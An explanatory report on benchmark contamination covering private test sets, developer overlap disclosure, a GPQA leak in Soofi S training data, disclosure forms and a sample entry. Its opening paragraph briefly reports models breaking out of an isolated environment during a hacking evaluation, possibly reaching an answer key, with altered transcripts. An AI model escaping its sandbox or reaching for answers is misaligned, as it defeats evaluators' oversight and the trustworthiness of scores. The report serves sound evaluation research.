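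Transcripts may not be enough for the most capable agents. In a July 2026 evaluation of hacking ability, run with some safety settings deliberately relaxed, models broke out of their isolated environment. Accounts differ on whether the models reached an answer key, and an independent investigation found altered transcripts. Angulo and colleagues rightly say that one incident is not enough to tell how common this is. Even so, the incident means that testers need a record of network activity that the agent cannot change.

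### Keeping the items private

Publishing a contamination test could spread the benchmark's items, because completion prompts contain parts of them and testers may post the replies online. The extra harm is probably small for a public benchmark, whose items are already on the web, but it is serious for withheld items. Withheld items can also leak without publication, through the prompts sent to a model. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which 42% of the papers reviewed may have leaked benchmark data to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, through interfaces whose terms did not rule out training on conversations. Those papers used 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks in this way.

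Benchmark creators could instead keep the whole test set private and publish only the scores. Someone still has to run the model on the test items, and every way of doing this requires trusting someone or something. Rajore and colleagues describe five ways to do it.

| Arrangement | Who could read the items | What the others have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The tester queries the developer's servers | The developer | The developer will not train on the items |
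| The items' owner runs an open model | Only the owner | The owner scores every model correctly |
| A third party runs both | The third party | The third party keeps both secret |
| Secure hardware runs both | Nobody except the owner | The hardware and its software work as intended |
| Both sides compute on encrypted data | Nobody except the owner | The cryptography is sound and both sides follow the protocol |

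Secure hardware hides what it is processing even from the company that hosts it. In Rajore and colleagues' tests with Llama 2 7B, it took about 1% longer per item than an ordinary server. Computing on encrypted data took about 230 times as long and required the two sides to exchange almost 200,000 gigabytes for 5,153 items. Both methods need the developer's cooperation. They are also poorly suited to agents that have to use the web or other outside tools, because the task itself may reveal the items.

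Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the questions. Truong and colleagues warn that a company that owns a private benchmark and also sells services to model developers could shape it, even subtly, to favour its clients. They propose keeping the questions and answers private but publishing what the benchmark is meant to measure and the evidence that it does. They base this on the SAT, an American college admissions test whose publisher keeps live questions secret but releases detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. They rate trust in a face recognition test run by a US government agency as high, and trust in SEAL, a set of private leaderboards from the company Scale AI, as only moderate.

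OpenAI needed access to the tasks and the hidden tests to find the faults in SWE-bench Pro, so published specifications would not have revealed them. A private benchmark therefore needs an auditor with full access and no stake in the result, though even an audited one prevents only direct leaks.

Pairing a public benchmark with a smaller private set requires less trust in the owner than keeping the whole benchmark private. Outsiders can inspect the public items and run the creators' contamination test on them. The private items show how a model does on questions it is unlikely to have seen. If the owner misreports the private scores, anyone can still check the public ones.

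## What should be published with a score, and by whom?

Three parties each have part of the information a reader needs to judge a score. The benchmark's creators know how they wrote and ordered the items, and they can supply the contamination test. The model's developer knows what was in the training data. The evaluator, who runs the benchmark, knows the model's settings, how often it refused and whether it looked anything up.

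### What developers know

In *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) argue that developers who publish results on a public test set should either release their training data or report how much of the test set appears in it. They say the problem arose because evaluation designers no longer specify both the training set and the test set. Benchmark creators choose the test items, but developers choose the training data, often without releasing it. They compare overlap figures to the confidence intervals that statisticians expect alongside a result.

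Zhang and colleagues examined the flagship models of 30 developers, using results published before September 2024, and found enough information on overlap between training and test data for nine. Four of the nine had open training data. For the other five, which included GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2, the developers had published their methods and findings. Among the remaining 21 developers, Google had given too little detail about its method for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the other 20 had published no analysis. Zhang and colleagues also contacted developers and obtained new information about three more models. Nobody seems to have repeated the count for today's models.

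The standard was easy to meet because Zhang and colleagues did not judge the quality of each developer's method. GPT-4 met it, yet they also use GPT-4 as one of their main examples of a misleading claim. OpenAI had reported strong results on Codeforces programming problems and said there was no contamination. Someone later found that GPT-4 solved all ten of the pre-2021 problems tested and none of the more recent ones. Ten problems is a small sample, and the newer ones may have been harder, but the example shows that a published overlap analysis is not enough to rule out contamination.

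Zhang and colleagues do not think tests by outsiders can replace reporting by developers. Among other problems, a developer can train a model not to reveal what it has seen, many copies of test items lack canary strings, and private test sets require everyone to trust their owners. Zhang and colleagues would keep these methods as checks on the figures that developers report.

Their proposal lets each developer choose its own method, so the figures could be as hard to compare as the entries in the CONDA registry. Benchmark creators could help by releasing a search script along with their prompts. Developers could then run the same search on their own data and publish the result without revealing the data.

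### A leak found in public training data

In July 2026, a German consortium released Soofi S, an open language model with about 30 billion parameters. Shortly afterwards, people examining QA-base, one of its published training datasets, found reworded questions in English and German from GPQA, a graduate-level science benchmark. The revised technical report, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026), confirms the leak and explains how it happened.

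QA-base was supposed to contain reworded questions from the training portions of 25 benchmarks. But GPQA has no training portion, only a single set of questions that has the default label "train" on Hugging Face, which hosts it. The consortium's software selected data by label, so it took the test questions. The same mistake let in TruthfulQA, BLiMP and the Inverse Scaling tasks. Droste and colleagues do not report scores on those three, but they disclosed the leaks so that nobody who tests the model on them will mistake a high score for ability.

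QA-base made up about 0.05% of the data pool for the later training stage that used it. In that stage, the model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of the benchmark, rose from 32.3% to 43.4%. Its scores also rose by 18.3 points on HumanEval and by 9.0 points on the science and technology subjects in MMLU, so the GPQA increase did not stand out. Nobody has measured how much of the GPQA increase came from the leak.

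The leak affected a published comparison. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) originally reported that Soofi S beat Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano by 9.6 points on GPQA-Diamond. The two models have the same architecture, and the consortium used the comparison to show the effect of its training data. Readers would naturally have taken the GPQA lead as a sign that the data had taught the model more science.

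Searching the data revealed this leak because people could read the data and recognise the questions, even though they were reworded. A recitation prompt or a canary string would probably have missed it because of the rewording.

Droste and colleagues removed GPQA from their results and recalculated the averages for all 16 models in their comparison. They also published a corrected dataset and stopped relying on labels. Their software now checks each source against a list based on the benchmark's original publication. They also search the final training data for runs of words that appear in their test sets. The list addresses the cause of the mistake, while the word search is less useful here because it can easily miss reworded or translated questions.

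According to The Decoder, members of the project see the incident as evidence that openness works. They have a point, because outsiders found within days what the developers had missed in months of work. But most developers do not publish data that outsiders could search. The consortium also cites a separate evaluation, on withheld questions, that confirmed its overall results, though Ellamind, the company that ran it, is a member of the consortium.

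### Why disclosure should accompany each score

Even a full account of the benchmark and the training data would leave out what happened when someone ran the test. Angulo and colleagues therefore want whoever publishes a score to attach a short record with four fields.

A score should be published with four entries. The first contains separate scores for groups of items, or strata, since a good average can hide poor results on, say, rare diseases. The second covers the elicitation budget, which includes the software that ran the model, the number of attempts, how the evaluator combined them and how much computing they used. The third lists contamination controls separately for each of the five routes by which an answer can reach a model. The last records whether anyone can produce new items from a published procedure.

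Each contamination entry can be "controlled", "not controlled", "unknown" or "not applicable". Angulo and colleagues defend "unknown" because no outsider can verify what was in a closed model's training data. A form without that option would penalise people for being honest. Angulo and colleagues also ask reporters to say why the answer is unknown, whether because outsiders could not find out, nobody checked, or someone knows but will not say. For example, evaluators who write "unknown" about whether an agent found answers during the run have probably not checked, because they have the transcripts.

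In a sample record for a clinical-genomics benchmark, direct contamination is marked "controlled" because the creators embedded a canary and did not publish the scored items with their answers. Derivative contamination is "not controlled" because the items come from published case reports. Temporal contamination is "unknown" because nobody can verify the training cutoff dates that developers report.

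The record also lists acquired contamination as "controlled" because the network was off and someone had reviewed the transcripts. But nobody had monitored whether the model stayed inside its test environment. The software that Angulo and colleagues supply for checking records flags this entry, which should be "unknown" under their rules. People can easily claim too much on such a form, and readers often could not tell. Angulo and colleagues acknowledge that the form cannot prevent false claims, although it makes missing ones obvious.

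The form's main gap for comparing scores is that it has no separate field for the size of a leak. Two models could both be marked "not controlled" for direct contamination even if one recites 2% of the items and the other 80%. Reporting the result of a creator-supplied test would fill this gap.

### How much evaluators disclose now

Angulo and colleagues also checked how much of this information existing documents contain. Their two outside coders began with 41 documents, and 38 remained after exclusions: 12 system cards (developers' reports on their models), 19 benchmark papers and seven third-party reports. The coders looked only at the first capability score in each document, so the audit would measure typical practice.

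Only two of the 38 documents (5%), both benchmark papers, fully addressed direct contamination, and none covered all five routes. None of the 12 system cards mentioned direct contamination in connection with the score that the coders examined. Some cards may discuss it for other benchmarks, so this result is not directly comparable with the count by Zhang and colleagues, but it gives no evidence that developers have become more open since 2024. More documents fully reported strata (39%) than elicitation budgets (13%) or regeneration (11%).

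The coders' low agreement matters more for some findings than for others. The finding that no document fully addressed derivative contamination is fairly secure. The coders' kappa on derivative contamination was zero, but they gave the same code 79% of the time. Almost every code was "absent", and kappa discounts agreement when one code is so common.

The disagreement about acquired contamination was more serious. The audit's reported rate is 5%, or one of the 21 documents to which the question applied, but it could be from 0% to 45% depending on how one resolves the disputed codes. A member of the design team settled the disputes, and the form now has a more explicit rule for when the question applies. Nobody has yet tested whether the new rule helps.

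### Evaluation Cards and official guidance

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that collects benchmark descriptions, test results and model information from existing databases, to avoid giving evaluators another form to fill in. The system then flags missing settings, incomplete documentation, scores that only one party has reported, and results that may not be comparable. It also records which subset and metric each score refers to, so that readers do not confuse a result on all of MATH with one on its algebra problems.

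Across 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or the prompt. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their results differed by more than the system's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Differences in set-up could therefore affect scores as much as some leaks do, and a contamination test would not remove those differences.

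This scheme covers contamination in only one item, shared with gaming and models' awareness of being tested, among the things to settle before the run. Because the scheme gathers published information, it also can't show a leak rate that nobody has published. The scheme could work well with the form from Angulo and colleagues, who suggest that reporters refer to an Evaluation Card for details the card already contains.

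Official guidance also covers running benchmarks in more detail than reporting contamination. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology announced draft voluntary practices in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. One of the draft's three parts covers analysing and reporting results. *New Report: Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* introduces another of the agency's publications, on the uncertainty in benchmark scores.

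*Best Practice* (2026) builds on the US draft. It was published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. It advises evaluators to consider the risk of contamination when they choose a benchmark, number each version of an evaluation, keep complete logs, report uncertainty and check transcripts for signs that a model searched for the answers. It does not advise them to report a leak rate, and the interpretation of results is outside its scope.

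The Network says that evaluators should always score every model's output in the same way, but may adapt the prompts to each model to find out what it can do at its best. This advice needs care when applied to contamination tests. Evaluators could publish the leak rate from the fixed prompt for comparisons and report anything they find with other prompts separately.

In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's innovation ministry, ISED, comes closer to a contamination test by proposing that creators withhold part of each benchmark and use the score on that part as a control. It warns that they may have to withhold a large share, because developers can use the released items to generate similar training data. It also asks evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and give confidence intervals for almost every result. For example, if a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly,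 the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival that answers 87 may not be better.

The US standards institute, NIST, is running tests on data that developers never see. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme from July 2026 that will initially test models that handle both images and text, on quantum science, genomics and public-safety video. This should reduce direct leaks in those tests, but it does not address contamination in public benchmark scores.

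### A sample entry

The following entry is for an invented model, Larkspur 2, on an invented mathematics benchmark, NumberWork. It combines a test supplied by the benchmark's creators with what the developer and the evaluator know. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

| Field | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | NumberWork 2.1, with 500 public and 200 withheld items | Creators |
| Contamination test | Version 1.3 | Creators |
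| Prompt | The first half of each question, sent as a chat message with the published instruction | Creators |
| Match rule | An item has leaked if at least two attempts give the rest of the question word for word | Creators |
| Detection rate | 62% of items, in a small open model trained on them five times | Creators |
| Model settings | Version of 3 November 2026, no tools, no added system prompt | Evaluator |
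| Attempts | Five per item at temperature 1, with refusals on 3% of prompts | Evaluator |
| Leak rate, public items | 60 of 500, or 12.0% (9.4–15.1%) | Evaluator |
| Leak rate, withheld items | 1 of 200, or 0.5% (0.1–2.8%) | Evaluator |
| Raw score | 410 of 500, or 82.0% (78.4–85.1%) | Evaluator |
| Adjusted score, without leaked items | 353 of 440, or 80.2% (76.3–83.7%) | Evaluator |
| Score on withheld items | 150 of 200, or 75.0% (68.6–80.5%) | Evaluator |
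| Overlap with training data | 71 of 500 public items share a run of 13 words with the pretraining data | Developer |
| Unknown: later training data | The developer has not disclosed whether it contains test items | Developer |
| Unknown: reworded copies | Nobody has searched for them | Developer |
| Unknown: reference answers | The test does not show whether the model saw them | Creators |
| Conflicts of interest | The developer paid for the evaluation | Evaluator |

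The leak rate on the withheld items suggests that lucky guesses account for only two or three of the 60 flagged items. Missed cases are a bigger concern. If e is the share of public items that the model saw, and the detection rate and false positive rate also hold for Larkspur 2, then

0.62e + 0.005(1 − e) = 0.12,

which gives e ≈ 19%, or about 93 items. This is a rough estimate, because the creators measured the detection rate on a different model. The developer's search found 71 items, but it covered only pretraining and only matching wording, so the two figures are compatible.

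The adjusted score may still be too high for the same reason. Larkspur 2 scored 80.2% on the public items that the test did not flag and 75.0% on the withheld ones. Undetected leaks could explain this 5.2-point gap, but its standard error is about 3.6 points, so the gap could also be due to chance. More withheld items would give a firmer answer.

Anyone comparing Larkspur 2 with a second model should check that both entries use the same versions of the benchmark and the test. If they do, the raw scores and leak rates come from the same procedure, though the models may still differ in how readily they recite. The entries would also show how open each developer is. One might report an overlap of 71 items, while another refuses to run the search and has "unknown: not assessed" in the same row. The second developer's score may still be sound, but readers have less reason to trust it.
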